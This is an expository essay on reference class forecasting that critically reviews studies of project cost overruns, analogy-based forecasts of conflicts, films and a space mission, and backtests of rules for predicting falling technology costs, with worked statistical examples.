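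A significance test is a poor way to choose between classes when one of them is tiny. The six British bridges and tunnels had a median overrun of 51%, compared with 20% for the worldwide class, yet the test gave p = 0.09. On a £100 million estimate, the choice is between a budget of £151 million and one of £120 million. Six projects are too few to establish the higher figure or to show that British bridges and tunnels resemble foreign ones. Even a significant difference would not prove that the narrower class forecasts better. That requires scoring both classes on projects that are in neither.

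Some differences between classes also disappear when another factor is taken into account. Across all transport projects, those planned to take three years overran by an estimated 13%, and those planned to take ten years by 30%. This trend was no longer significant once Oxford Global Projects allowed for project type. Splitting the classes by both type and duration would have left far fewer cases in each class for little gain.

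### Similarity against size

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose overruns vary around their class average with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. A broad class has 100 projects, but its true average is 10 points too high for the new project. A narrow class has the right true average but only five projects. The expected squared error of each class's observed average is

(bias)² + (standard deviation)² / number of projects

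The expected squared error is 10² + 40²/100 = 116 for the broad class, a typical error of 10.8 points, and 40²/5 = 320 for the narrow class, a typical error of 17.9 points. The narrow class would need at least 14 projects to do better than the broad one. If the classes share no projects, a weighted average that gives the narrow class 27% of the weight has a typical error of 9.2 points, lower than either class alone. But a forecaster doesn't know the broad class's bias in advance, and only past forecasts can show how large such biases usually are.

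Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, looked for the best balance using real projects. They interviewed 76 project managers from Belgium and Italy about which properties make projects similar, and collected records of 52 projects from them. They then built reference classes from the six best properties, using between one and six at a time, and compared the corrected forecasts with the original ones. Their preliminary results give the average improvement in accuracy, in percentage points:

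| Shared properties | Time | Cost | Time, with variance term | Cost, with variance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 1.13 | −9.15 | −7.37 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 1.20 | −7.75 | −5.78 |
| 3 | 3.56 | 2.65 | −7.46 | −4.67 |
| 4 | 4.12 | 3.52 | −5.97 | −2.63 |
| 5 | 6.89 | 3.82 | −4.21 | −2.02 |
| 6 | 6.56 | 3.15 | −3.60 | −1.86 |

Without the variance term, narrower classes did better up to five properties, for both time and cost. This is nearly the opposite of Theising's result for companies, where the loosest way of combining characteristics did best at every horizon, but the two tests measured different things. Theising checked whether the spread of outcomes was right across thousands of companies, which is possible even when a class doesn't distinguish one company from another. Servranckx and colleagues measured how close the forecast came for each project, so a class that separated risky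 projects from safe ones could score better.

The apparent peak at five properties is weak evidence that five work better than six. If each row averages over the possible combinations of properties, the five-property row averages six combinations, while the six-property row depends on only one. The drop from five properties to six is 0.33 points for time and 0.67 for cost, which could easily be noise with 52 projects.

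The classes must also have been very small. Even if each property divided the projects into only two groups, two properties would define four classes with an average of 13 projects each. Five properties would define 32 classes, and six would define 64, more than the number of projects. Some combinations of properties are more common than others, so some classes would be larger than average, but few could have reached the 20 projects that Oxford Global Projects asks for. It is surprising that such small classes helped at all. A larger set of projects might show whether the gains last.

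The variance term made every version worse than the original estimates. Servranckx and colleagues suggest that it overcorrected, replacing overly optimistic forecasts with overly pessimistic ones. The harm shrank as the classes narrowed, as one would expect if projects in narrow classes varied less.

There is a more general reason to expect a safety margin to do badly here. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) explains that a reference class both shifts the best guess and widens the range around it. A budget with an 80% chance of being enough should be too high for most projects, so a score based on closeness will punish it for doing its job. The usual score for such a forecast is the pinball loss. For an uplift *q* at probability *p* and an actual overrun *y*, it is

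p × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − p) × (q − y) if y is below q

With an 80% uplift of 45%, an actual overrun of 60% scores 0.8 × 15 = 12 points, while one of 20% scores 0.2 × 25 = 5. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true 80th percentile of overruns. A backtest could use this score to compare the British and world uplifts, or a mixture of them.

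### Cross-validation and dates

In the journal version, *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations* (2021), Servranckx and colleagues used cross-validation on the same 52 projects. In cross-validation, the tester sets aside some cases, builds the forecasting rule from the rest, scores it on those set aside, and repeats this with different cases. They measured accuracy both within and between reference classes. They again found that accuracy rises as more properties define a class, but warned that the shrinking classes make the results less reliable. They also found that accuracy depends on which properties a forecaster combines, not only on how many.

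Ordinary cross-validation keeps a project's own outcome out of its uplift, but it can still use later projects to set the uplift for earlier ones. A project approved in 2010 could get an uplift based on projects that finished in 2015, whose outcomes a forecaster in 2010 could not have known. Theising's timing rule excludes such cases.

How much ignoring dates matters depends on why projects overrun. If overruns come from stable estimating habits, it does little harm, because projects from 2015 are about as informative as those from 2005. But a jump in steel prices raises the cost of every project under construction at the time, so when the tester sets one of them aside, the costs of the others still reflect the increase. Narrow classes may benefit most from this, because projects that share many properties may also come from the same firm and the same few years.

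Limiting each forecast to projects that had already finished would leave little data. The forecast for the twentieth project to start could use at most 19 earlier ones, and fewer if some were still under construction. Sorting those 19 by five properties would leave many classes empty. A tester could report both cross-validation on all 52 projects and a date-limited test on the later ones. If sorting by five properties beat sorting by one in cross-validation but not in the date-limited test, shared timing would be a likely explanation.

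Timing may also have affected the choice of properties, because the managers who ranked them had supplied the projects and may have remembered which ones went badly. They could then have favored properties that separated those projects from the rest. Asking managers is still safer than searching for the six properties that best fit the data, but asking other managers with no connection to the projects would have been even safer.

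### One project, and several hundred

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compares reference class forecasting with two standard methods. One is Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many possible outcomes from assumed ranges for the parts of a project. The other is earned value management, which projects the final cost and finishing date from spending and progress so far. Reference class forecasting did best for both time and cost.

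*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 articles, describes a test in which Batselier and Vanhoucke forecast a single construction project using four classes, ranging from all construction projects to office finishing works. Reference class forecasting beat its rivals only when the class was similar enough to the project. This supports narrow classes over broad ones, but with one project, the winner is simply the class whose average overrun happened to be closest to the project's, and a different office project could have favored another class.

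Batselier and Vanhoucke scored the methods on accuracy, timeliness and stability, and the stability criterion also automatically favored reference classes. It measured how little a forecast changed during the project. A reference class forecast stays fixed once work begins, so it is perfectly stable even if it is inaccurate.

Larger tests mostly compare using an uplift with using none. In Bayram and Al-Jibouri's study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, uplifts brought the contract sums closer to the final costs, according to Cantarelli and colleagues. In a separate analysis, reference classes gave the best forecasts before the design stage, when planners had only a rough cost per unit of floor area. Once a detailed design existed, regression and a simple neural-network method did better. Chadee and colleagues (2023) backtested the method on public housing and found that applying the 50% uplift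 gave a figure closer to the actual cost than the contract price.

When most estimates are too low, almost any moderate uplift will improve them. A sensible baseline would be to add 10% to every contract, or to add the average overrun of all earlier buildings. Without such a comparison, a tester can't tell whether the class matters or the contract prices were just too low. The test is also out-of-sample only if the buildings used to calculate the uplifts are not the ones being scored.

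One study in the review compared ways of weighting past projects. Zani, Adey and Carroll (2024) gave some projects more weight than others and reported more accurate forecasts than with the usual equal weights. They tested the weights in a simulated application to data from earlier studies, and Cantarelli and colleagues advise caution until there are wider tests.

Fridgeirsson (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting in Icelandic Transport Infrastructure Projects*, examined 80 projects that Iceland's road administration completed between 2007 and 2011. He split them into 110 segments, and his final classes contained 65 roads and 11 bridges and underpasses. Roads overran the administration's estimates by an average of 6%, so the estimates needed little correction. He called the results inconclusive and saw no urgent need for the administration to change its method.

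The class of bridges was especially unreliable because it had only 11 projects, and seven of them lacked a precise final cost. A bridge budget needed no uplift for a 50% chance of being enough but a 29% uplift for an 80% chance, so a small change in the accepted risk would have changed the budget a great deal. Fridgeirsson calculated the uplifts from the same projects he used to judge the method, so his study describes past errors but does not test forecasts of new projects.

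His most useful result for anyone building a reference class is that the uplift depends on who made the estimates. For the same 65 roads, the 50% uplift was 5% on the administration's estimates but 23% on those of the winning contractors. Contractors compete on price, so the winner tends to be one who estimated low. Two identical roads can therefore belong in different reference classes if different people estimated their costs.

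The stage of the estimate also matters. In Oxford Global Projects' worldwide data, the 80% uplift for roads falls from 108% at the first business case to 47% at the final one, while the 50% uplift stays at 16%. A class that mixed early and late estimates would give the wrong safety margin at both stages, even if the roads themselves were perfectly comparable.

### After Britain changed its budgets

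Britain made reference class forecasting mandatory for major projects in 2003. An earlier review for the Treasury had found an average cost overrun of 38% across 50 large public projects. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, used real budgets rather than a backtest and found an average overrun of 5% across 39 transport projects approved after the change and completed before 2019.

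Park argues that backtests can't show whether the method works in practice, because they use projects already approved, funded and finished. Planners who want a project approved may behave differently when they know an official correction is coming, and only real decisions can show whether they do. But real decisions are a poor guide to forecast accuracy, because raising a budget automatically lowers the measured overrun.

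In a hypothetical example, two projects are each estimated at £100 million but cost £110 million and £166 million, an average overrun of 38%. If a funder adds 31.4% to both estimates, each budget becomes £131.4 million. One project then comes in 16% under budget and the other goes 26% over, for an average overrun of 5%. The increase is valuable because it removes most of the average error, but it doesn't help the funder predict which project will be more expensive, and a weighting scheme is supposed to help with that prediction.

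The spread in Park's British sample suggests that this problem remained. The median project came in 4.76% under budget, but results ranged from 58% under to 176% over, with a standard deviation of nearly 40 percentage points.

Construction budgets can also change the costs they are meant to predict. Managers may spend money because it is in the budget, or drop part of a project to stay within the limit. In a backtest, the new uplift could not have influenced the costs, so the backtest is a cleaner test of the uplift as a forecast, but not of the policy of setting budgets with it.

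The before and after samples also differ. The Treasury's review covered large public procurement in general, while 35 of Park's 39 British projects were roads, which tend to overrun less than buildings or railways. Oxford Global Projects found an average overrun of 20% for British roads, measured against estimates without a risk allowance. Adding the original 15% road uplift to those estimates would leave an average overrun of 1.20/1.15 − 1 = 4.3%, close to the 4.66% that Park found for roads. The two road samples cover different periods, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that planners' underlying estimates need not have improved, and that the 38% baseline exaggerates the effect.

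Park tried to rule out general improvements in construction by adding 68 American projects whose planners used Monte Carlo simulation. The planners set budgets to have a 70% chance of being enough, but only 53% of the projects stayed within them. In Britain, 62% of projects stayed within budgets set to have a 50% chance of being enough. That result is consistent with the target, since 39 projects would do at least that well about one time in ten if the true chance were 50%. After adjusting the British budgets to the American level of risk, Park found a significant difference in average overruns (p = 0.03), though the evidence was weaker for roads alone (p = 0.09). The comparison supports the British approach to budgeting, but it can't separate the effect of reference classes from the effects of other differences between the two countries.

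### The critics and their best evidence

Peter Love and colleagues dispute the method's explanation for overruns. In Cantarelli and colleagues' summary of that work, overruns come more from complexity, uncertainty and ordinary mistakes than from systematic optimism, and estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. Large projects also have teams of estimators, whose individual biases may partly cancel out.

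However, an uplift does not depend on optimism having caused the overruns. If contractors underestimated old bridges because the ground was hard to survey, and the ground under new bridges is just as hard to survey, the old overruns still help predict new ones. The criticism matters more when choosing a reference class. If complexity causes overruns, a complex railway may have more in common with a complex power station than with another railway, and grouping projects by industry would be a mistake.

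Love and colleagues also describe the uplift as a "contingency on a contingency", since planners may already have added a margin for risk. Oxford Global Projects avoids this double counting by applying its uplifts only to base estimates without such margins, but planners can still offset an uplift by lowering their estimates. A planner who wants an approved budget of £100 million and expects a 15% uplift can submit an estimate of £87 million. Once such projects finish, their larger overruns enter the reference class and raise the next uplift, which gives planners a reason to submit even lower estimates. A backtest on estimates from before the policy would not show this effect.

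Flyvbjerg himself thought the method had little potential where deliberate political distortion was the main problem. Kahneman disagreed and told Park that it should reduce such distortion too, provided an independent agency did the checking. Cantarelli and colleagues likewise recommend that one team make the estimate and another apply the uplift. They think most of the current criticism concerns how organizations use the method, not its basic logic.

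*The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) gives the most detailed account of a failure. In 2009, the Danish parliament granted 23.6 billion kroner to replace all the country's railway signals. The budget was based on reference class forecasting. By 2017, managers expected to spend the whole reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least nine years late and deliver less than they had planned. Themsen argues that no technique can remove bias from the outside, because the people and tools that produce an estimate introduce biases of their own.

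If a budget has an 80% chance of being enough, one project in five should exceed it, so one failure can't refute the forecast. But the Danish case does show a weakness in the usual score. A project that uses its reserve, runs nine years late and delivers less than planned might still count as having little or no cost overrun. A backtest of cost uplifts would need to compare each project with what its planners originally promised. Otherwise, a forecast would look good because the railway that was built was smaller and cheaper.

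A more accurate budget does not guarantee better decisions either. In another study from the review by Cantarelli and colleagues, Jenkins and colleagues (2022) applied uplifts to 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. The higher cost estimates would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some that turned out to be worth building, since a class broad enough to give every dam a large uplift can't separate the two. The method did not improve the set's overall economic performance.

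### Regrouping the same projects

*Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define "Similar"* (2026), a post on a project management blog, regroups American mass transit projects that are usually classed as light rail, metro or heavy rail. It uses a clustering algorithm to group them by physical features, including track length, number of stations, share of track underground and rolling stock. The algorithm did not use costs or delays, so it could not simply put the most expensive failures together. The new groups had different overruns from the old ones, so the uplifts changed too.

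A funder could therefore get a different budget for the same railway without learning anything new about it. The author recommends that forecasters justify their definition of similarity and report how the uplift changes under other definitions. This would make it harder to choose a class because it gives a convenient answer, but would not show which class is most accurate.

Finding the best grouping would require scoring the clusters and the usual categories on the same later projects, and there are few projects to spare. *Cost Overruns in U.S. Rail Transit Projects* (2020) covers four decades and describes its 83 projects as the largest sample of its kind. Four equal clusters would have about 21 projects each, just above the British minimum. Holding back the most recent 20 projects for the test would leave fewer than 16 in each.

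## Similarity judged by people: films, investments, conflicts and a space mission

Theising could rank companies by similarity because they had published their accounts for decades. Most forecasters have no such records, so they think of a few past cases and rely on the ones that seem most like the new case. This method is hard to test, because anyone who knows enough history to suggest good comparisons may also remember how the case being forecast turned out.

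### Investments and films

In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) tested forecasts based on analogies, past cases that someone considers comparable to the new one. In their first test, on private-equity investment decisions, forming a reference class of analogies worked better than relying on a few that the decision maker already knew well.

Familiar cases are a poor sample because people tend to remember the unusual ones. Green and Armstrong (2004) suggest in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* that people may also stop looking once they find a case that supports their forecast. One of their examples is an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, which the US Environmental Protection Agency approved after comparing the site only with Milford Haven in Wales. But Milford Haven had not yet operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996, the supertanker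 Sea Empress ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

Investors also seem to treat their own deals as special. *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns*, on the finance website A Simple Model, recounts an experiment from David Epstein's book *Range*. Private-equity professionals forecast the return on a deal they were working on and on outside deals they had looked at only briefly. The deals were very similar, but the forecasts for their own were 50% higher on average, equivalent to expecting 30% instead of 20%. The forecasts were therefore inconsistent, but only the actual returns could show which were closer.

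According to *Assessing Box Office Performance* (2014), a producer deciding whether to fund a script usually picks five to ten similar films and uses their box-office revenue as a benchmark. At this stage, the producer doesn't know who will direct or act in the film, and there is no agreed way to measure how similar two scripts are.

In their second test, Lovallo and colleagues forecast film revenues with a method they call similarity-based forecasting, which combines a reference class with case-based decision making, a form of similarity weighting. It produced better forecasts than regression models, which estimate how revenue varies with measured features of past films and apply the same formula to every new film.

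The simplest way to turn similarity ratings into weights is to divide each rating by the total. In this invented example, the ratings run from 0 to 10:

| Past film | Revenue | Similarity rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 million | 8 | 0.32 |
| B | $50 million | 7 | 0.28 |
| C | $80 million | 5 | 0.20 |
| D | $120 million | 3 | 0.12 |
| E | $320 million | 2 | 0.08 |

Equal weights give a forecast of $120 million, similarity weights give about $80 million, and the most similar film alone gives $30 million. Raising film E's similarity rating from 2 to 4 adds almost $18 million to the similarity-weighted forecast. The rater probably knows that E was a hit, so someone who is hopeful about the new script may rate the two as more alike.

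Human raters can take account of a film's story and tone, which a regression may not include, so beating regression doesn't show that the similarity weights helped. To show that, the weighted forecast would also have to beat the plain average of the same films, using ratings from people who saw only what a producer knows when funding the script. Raters who know the eventual cast can pick closer comparisons than the producer could have.

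### Disguising the target

Film and investment forecasts are numerical. Green and Armstrong studied a harder subject, how people in a conflict will act. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007) compared experts' unaided judgment with a procedure for using analogies to forecast decisions in eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over river water.

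Green and Armstrong used real conflicts whose outcomes they knew, so an expert might have known the outcomes too. To keep experts from recognizing the conflicts, they disguised the cases where they thought it necessary. The two countries in the water dispute became Midistan and Deltaland, and a country where artists had occupied a museum became Histavia. Each description was at most two pages long and came with a list of three to six possible outcomes.

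The questionnaire then asked whether the expert recognized the conflict and, if so, which one it was. Experts correctly identified a conflict in eight cases, and Green and Armstrong discarded those responses. This check relies on experts being honest and noticing that they remember something. A vague memory of reading about a similar dispute might influence an expert's answer without leading them to name the case.

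The forecasts' accuracy provides a second check on whether experts remembered the outcomes. If many had, their unaided judgments should have been far better than chance. They were right 32% of the time, compared with 28% for random guessing, so memory can't have helped much.

One description was barely disguised. It named the National Football League, its players' union and the officials on both sides, and said their agreement would expire in July 1982. Yet only 18% of the unaided forecasts were right. Disguising a target also doesn't prevent experts from using analogies from after the event. These experts took part in the early 2000s, and the instructions did not tell them to leave out analogies from after 1982, so they could have used the baseball strike of 1994, which no forecaster in 1982 could have known about.

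Disguising a conflict also removes information that a real forecaster would have. An expert following the museum occupation at the time might have known the ministers involved and how they had handled earlier protests. With the country's name hidden, the expert couldn't look this up or use the government's own record as a reference class. This may hurt unaided judgment more than analogies, because people can often recall a similar dispute from an outline alone, while a specialist can't use knowledge of the people involved without knowing who they are. Analogies might therefore help less in live cases.

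### The rule and the results

In the structured version, each expert listed as many analogies as possible, noted how they resembled and differed from the target, and rated the similarity of each from 0 to 10. The expert also matched each analogy's outcome to one of the listed outcomes for the target. The researchers then applied a fixed rule that took the outcome of the expert's highest-rated analogy as the forecast. If two analogies tied, the forecast was the outcome best supported by the expert's analogies as a whole.

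In a sample questionnaire for the takeover, the expert rated a bank takeover 8 for similarity, a merger of government agencies 4 and a merger of two facilities 3. The bid in the bank takeover had succeeded at about the price first offered, so that outcome became the forecast.

The accuracy figures, with the number of forecasts in brackets:

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
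|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 0% (8) | 8% (12) |
| Artists' occupation of a museum | 17% | 10% (20) | 27% (11) |
| Football players' pay | 25% | 18% (11) | 57% (14) |
| Regrading of an employee's job | 25% | 31% (13) | 36% (14) |
| Investment in new plants | 33% | 36% (14) | 38% (8) |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 38% (17) | 50% (12) |
| River water | 33% | 50% (8) | 92% (12) |
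| Nurses' pay | 33% | 73% (15) | 57% (14) |
| Average | 28% | 32% (106) | 46% (97) |

Analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. To test the difference, Green and Armstrong treated each conflict as one observation, which is right because experts judging the same dispute tend to make the same mistakes. If analogies made no difference, each of the eight gaps would have been equally likely to go in either direction. Of the 256 possible combinations of directions, 11 give a total gain at least as large as the observed one, which gives their one-tailed p-value of 0.04. Allowing for the possibility that analogies do harm doubles it to about 0.09.

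Most of the gain comes from football and river water. Without those two, the average advantage falls from 14 percentage points to about 5.

The comparison behind the water result is also unequal. Of the 141 forecasts from experts who were supposed to use analogies, 44 came from people who couldn't think of any, and Green and Armstrong counted these as unaided. They reasoned that this favored unaided judgment, since the 44 were slightly more accurate than the other unaided forecasts. But all eight unaided forecasts for the water dispute and all eight for the takeover came from such experts. In those two conflicts, the table compares people who knew of a similar case with people who didn't, and the first group may have known more about the subject.

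A fairer comparison, possible for the other six conflicts, counts all experts in the group whose instructions they received. The published percentages imply that experts told to use analogies were right about 43% of the time, including those who thought of none, and experts without those instructions about 32%, so an advantage of about 11 points remains. However, the researchers did not assign experts at random, and the analogy questionnaire put some people off because it took more effort.

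### Which experts to trust

Some experts' analogies were much more useful than others'. Forecasts were right 38% of the time when the expert offered one analogy and 56% when the expert offered at least two. They were right 49% of the time when the analogies came from the experience of the expert or someone close to them, compared with 37% when the expert knew the analogies only from other accounts. When an expert had at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one, accuracy rose to 60%.

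That last figure comes from only 23 forecasts, about three per conflict. The remaining 72 forecasts with the necessary information averaged 39%. Looking at several subgroups also makes it easier to find a high number by luck, although more analogies and closer experience could both plausibly improve a forecast.

Experts with at least five years in conflict management, however, did slightly worse with analogies than those with less experience. In a companion paper, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004), Green and Armstrong report the same pattern for forecasts made without analogies. The more experienced experts were right 29% of the time and the less experienced 36%. Students with no relevant expertise were right 29% of the time, close to the experts' overall 32%.

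This is useful to anyone assembling a panel because they can see how many analogies an expert has, and where each came from, before the outcome is known. They don't need a record of the expert's past accuracy, as they would for performance weights.

### One analogy or all of them

The rule throws away every analogy except the top one. To see whether this wasted information, Green and Armstrong tried four other rules on all 210 analogies that had both a rating and an outcome. Suppose an expert has three analogies. One has a rating of 8 and points to outcome X, and the other two have ratings of 5 and point to outcome Y. The rules would treat them as follows:

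| Rule | Forecast in the example | Accuracy in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of the top-rated analogy | X | 46% |
| Outcome with the most analogies | Y | 40% |
| Outcome with the highest total rating | Y | 39% |
| Divide between outcomes by total rating | 44% X, 56% Y | 40% |
| Divide between outcomes by average rating | 62% X, 38% Y | 39% |

Counting the analogies weights them equally, while adding up their ratings weights them by similarity. The two methods scored 40% and 39%, so weighting by similarity didn't help. Choosing the single most similar case did better than either.

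Green and Armstrong chose the top-analogy rule before testing its accuracy and tried the alternatives afterwards. The alternatives did not beat it in any of four attempts, even though they gave more weight to experts with several analogies, who were more accurate. An expert with three analogies, for example, effectively supplied three forecasts. But a gap of six or seven points across eight conflicts could still be luck, and the researchers did not report a significance test for it.

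If the gap is real, the ratings may rank analogies usefully without measuring how much more informative one is than another. An analogy rated 8 gets only 1.6 times the weight of one rated 5, and perhaps it should get five times as much. A tester could try steeper weights, such as the squared ratings, but would need new conflicts to test them on.

Experts might also first decide what will happen and then give the highest rating to an analogy that agrees. The top-analogy rule would then be an indirect way of asking for their opinion. The evidence is mostly against this. After rating their analogies, the experts also made their own forecasts, which were right 42% of the time. In the 22 cases where an expert's forecast contradicted his or her own analogies, the forecast was right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

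All these scores measure only whether the chosen outcome was right, which suits a rule that names one outcome. As a probability forecast, the top-analogy rule would be badly overconfident. If it gives 100% to an outcome that happens 46% of the time, its Brier score for that outcome is 0.54. Forecasting 46% every time would score 0.25. The lower-rated analogies might still help a forecaster who needs probabilities decide how far below 100% to go, even if using them makes the top choice less accurate.

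Using only the closest case also means using a reference class of one. This can work when the forecast is a choice among three or four outcomes, but one case can't show how widely a quantity varies. For quantities, Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) describe a different approach in *Forecasting Principles*. In their example, a forecaster estimates demand for cinema seats in a new suburb by averaging data from suburbs that experts consider similar.

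Role-playing produced more accurate forecasts of these conflicts than past cases did. In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green (2003) also had students act out each dispute as the people involved, and used their decision as the forecast. These forecasts were right 62% of the time, compared with 45% for structured analogies. The role players may have worked out something about how each side would react to the other that a list of past outcomes leaves out.

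### Imagining 100 similar situations

Finding real analogies takes knowledge, so Green and Armstrong also tested a shortcut. Kahneman and Tversky had proposed that people forecast better when they think of a case as one of many. Green and Armstrong therefore asked some students to imagine 100 situations like the one described and say how many would end in each outcome. Other students chose the most likely outcome or gave probabilities.

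The 52 students, each paid about $20, read descriptions of four conflicts and had around half an hour for each. The researchers assigned them to the two versions at random, so this is the cleanest comparison in either paper. They discarded the responses of four students who said they recognized a situation. For the frequency version, the researchers took the outcome with the highest number as the forecast.

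Forecasts from frequencies and forecasts from the ordinary question were both right 33% of the time, out of 89 and 96 forecasts respectively. Among the individual conflicts, frequencies did better on the takeover (50% against 25%) and worse on the employee's job (11% against 46%). Each of these percentages comes from only 9 to 13 forecasts, so the differences are probably mostly noise.

Many students also gave numbers that didn't add up to 100. Just over half the responses totalled 100, while 35% came to more and 11% to less. Leaving out the responses that didn't total 100 made no difference to the conclusion.

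The shortcut's failure isn't surprising, because imagining 100 takeovers tells a student nothing about how often real takeovers succeed. Unlike Kahneman's curriculum expert, these students had to invent the base rate as well as the cases.

The scoring may have hidden a smaller benefit. A student who answered 40, 30, 20 and 10 got the same mark as one who answered 97, 1, 1 and 1, because only the highest number counted. If thinking about many cases makes people less overconfident without changing which outcome they rate most likely, this scoring would not detect it.

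### One space mission, three attempts

Litsiou, Polychronakis, Karami and Nikolopoulos used a single disguised case in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects* (2019). They described a European mission to another planet, costing £250–300 million, as if it had not yet begun. Business students forecast what share of its five scientific objectives it would achieve, choosing from 0–20%, 21–40%, 41–60%, 61–80% and 81–100%. The mission had achieved 80% of them.

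The students also answered two yes-or-no questions, on whether the mission would find water and whether it would take close-up pictures. Everyone got both right, so only the question about objectives could show a difference between the methods.

They first answered alone, with five minutes and no guidance. Two days later, they had 15 minutes to list and rate analogies before answering again. Seven days after the first attempt, they met in groups of six or seven for about three hours, including an hour of introductions and dinner. Each group discussed its members' analogies and then agreed on a forecast.

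Litsiou and colleagues report accuracy as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct answers | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, unaided | 22.64% | 12 of 53 | 10.6 |
| Alone, with analogies | 27.27% | 12 of 44 | 8.8 |
| In groups, with analogies | 57.14% | apparently 4 of 7 | 1.4 |

The paper mentions 45 students in the second stage and eight groups in the third, but neither number fits the reported percentages, so one student and one group may be missing from the results.

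The number of correct answers was the same with analogies as without them. The percentage rose only because nine fewer students were counted in the second stage. The same result would have occurred if those nine had all been wrong the first time and nobody else had changed their answer. Neither score is clearly better than guessing with a one-in-five chance of being right, which would produce at least 12 correct answers out of 44 about 15% of the time.

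The groups did better, and seven groups guessing at random would get at least four right only about once in 30 tries. But one group changing its answer would have moved the score by 14 percentage points. By this stage, the students had also seen the question twice and had several days to think about it. They had much more time, other people to talk to and laptops with internet access. The same students went through all three stages in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the effects of practice, discussion and analogies.

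Grouping can also raise a score without any of these. If slightly more students favored the right range than any other, most groups could have reached it simply by voting, even though only about a quarter of the individuals were right. Collaboration did not help in Green and Armstrong's study, where experts who worked with others were right 42% of the time and those who worked alone 44%. Their groups were informal, though, so the two studies did not test quite the same thing.

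The students' internet access weakens the disguise, because the description listed the mission's five objectives almost like a technical summary, and a group searching for comparable missions could have found the real one. The printed questionnaire had no question about whether the students recognized it. It also included a worked example, the Apollo Moon landing, with a similarity rating of 8 and 41–60% of its objectives achieved. The correct answer for the disguised mission was in a different range, so the example would have misled anyone who took it as a hint.

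Litsiou and colleagues also left out a fixed rule for turning the students' analogy ratings into forecasts, so their study didn't test a weighting scheme. Each student or group decided how to use the ratings. Litsiou and colleagues suggest comparing groups that use analogies with groups that don't, and testing the original procedure with its fixed rule.

Such a test would need more than one mission. Everyone in this experiment answered the same question, and the right answer was fairly optimistic. If talking in groups simply makes students more hopeful about space missions, the groups would score well on this mission and badly on one that failed.

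## Past technologies: a technology's own trend against the record of many

A test on technology costs can use dozens of cases, each with a new outcome every year. The usual method is hindcasting, a backtest that uses every possible starting date. The tester starts from a past year, fits a rule to the data up to then, and forecasts every later year on record. The tester then moves forward a year and repeats the process, and finally groups the errors by horizon, the number of years ahead each forecast was made.

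The narrowest reference class for forecasting a technology's cost is its own past costs, and a much broader one is the records of other technologies.

### Six rules for falling costs

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, hindcast the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. Each had an unbroken record of between 10 and 39 years. They compared six rules, which differ in what they use to predict the cost of a unit:

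| Rule | Predicts cost from |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time |
| Wright | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production a year earlier |
| Goddard | Annual production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production |

Moore's law was originally about the number of transistors on a chip. In its general form, a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of airplanes, cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The cost of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling for more than four decades, according to Our World in Data.

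Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's rule did worse at short horizons, and the rule of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did worse at long ones. Nordhaus's rule fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors on later years. Nagy and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting and dropped the rule from the final comparison.

Moore's and Wright's laws did about equally well because production of most of these technologies grew roughly exponentially, and the two laws give the same forecast when cumulative production grows at a constant rate. For example, if cumulative production grows by 36% a year, it doubles about every 2.25 years, so a 20% fall in cost with each doubling is a fall of about 9% a year.

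The test also favored Wright's law by giving it each later year's actual production figure, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Wright's law needs this figure because it predicts the cost at a given level of production. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 paper on space launch, uses Wright's law to forecast the cost in 2040, but must first assume that the payload sent to orbit will keep growing by 13.3% a year. Moore's law needs no such assumption, so its near-tie with Wright's law is more impressive.

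Averaging the two laws would probably add little. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. If two forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging them cuts the mean squared error by only 5%.

Nagy and colleagues found that forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules.

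### A range for the price of solar panels

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, set out to forecast a range of costs as well as a central figure. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and K is the standard deviation of those changes. Shocks accumulate, so an unexpectedly expensive year raises the forecast for every later year. Nagy and colleagues instead fitted a trend line through the whole record, so their forecast could start far from the latest price.

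If the shocks are independent, a forecast τ years ahead, made from the last *m* yearly changes, has an error variance of

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from not knowing the true drift. In a ten-year forecast from five yearly changes, the terms are 10 and 20, so most of the error comes from estimating the drift. With 33 changes, the second term falls to 3.

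Farmer and Lafond also allowed part of each year's shock to carry over into the next year. A parameter θ sets the size of this effect, and the variance becomes

K² × A / (1 + θ²), where A = −2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

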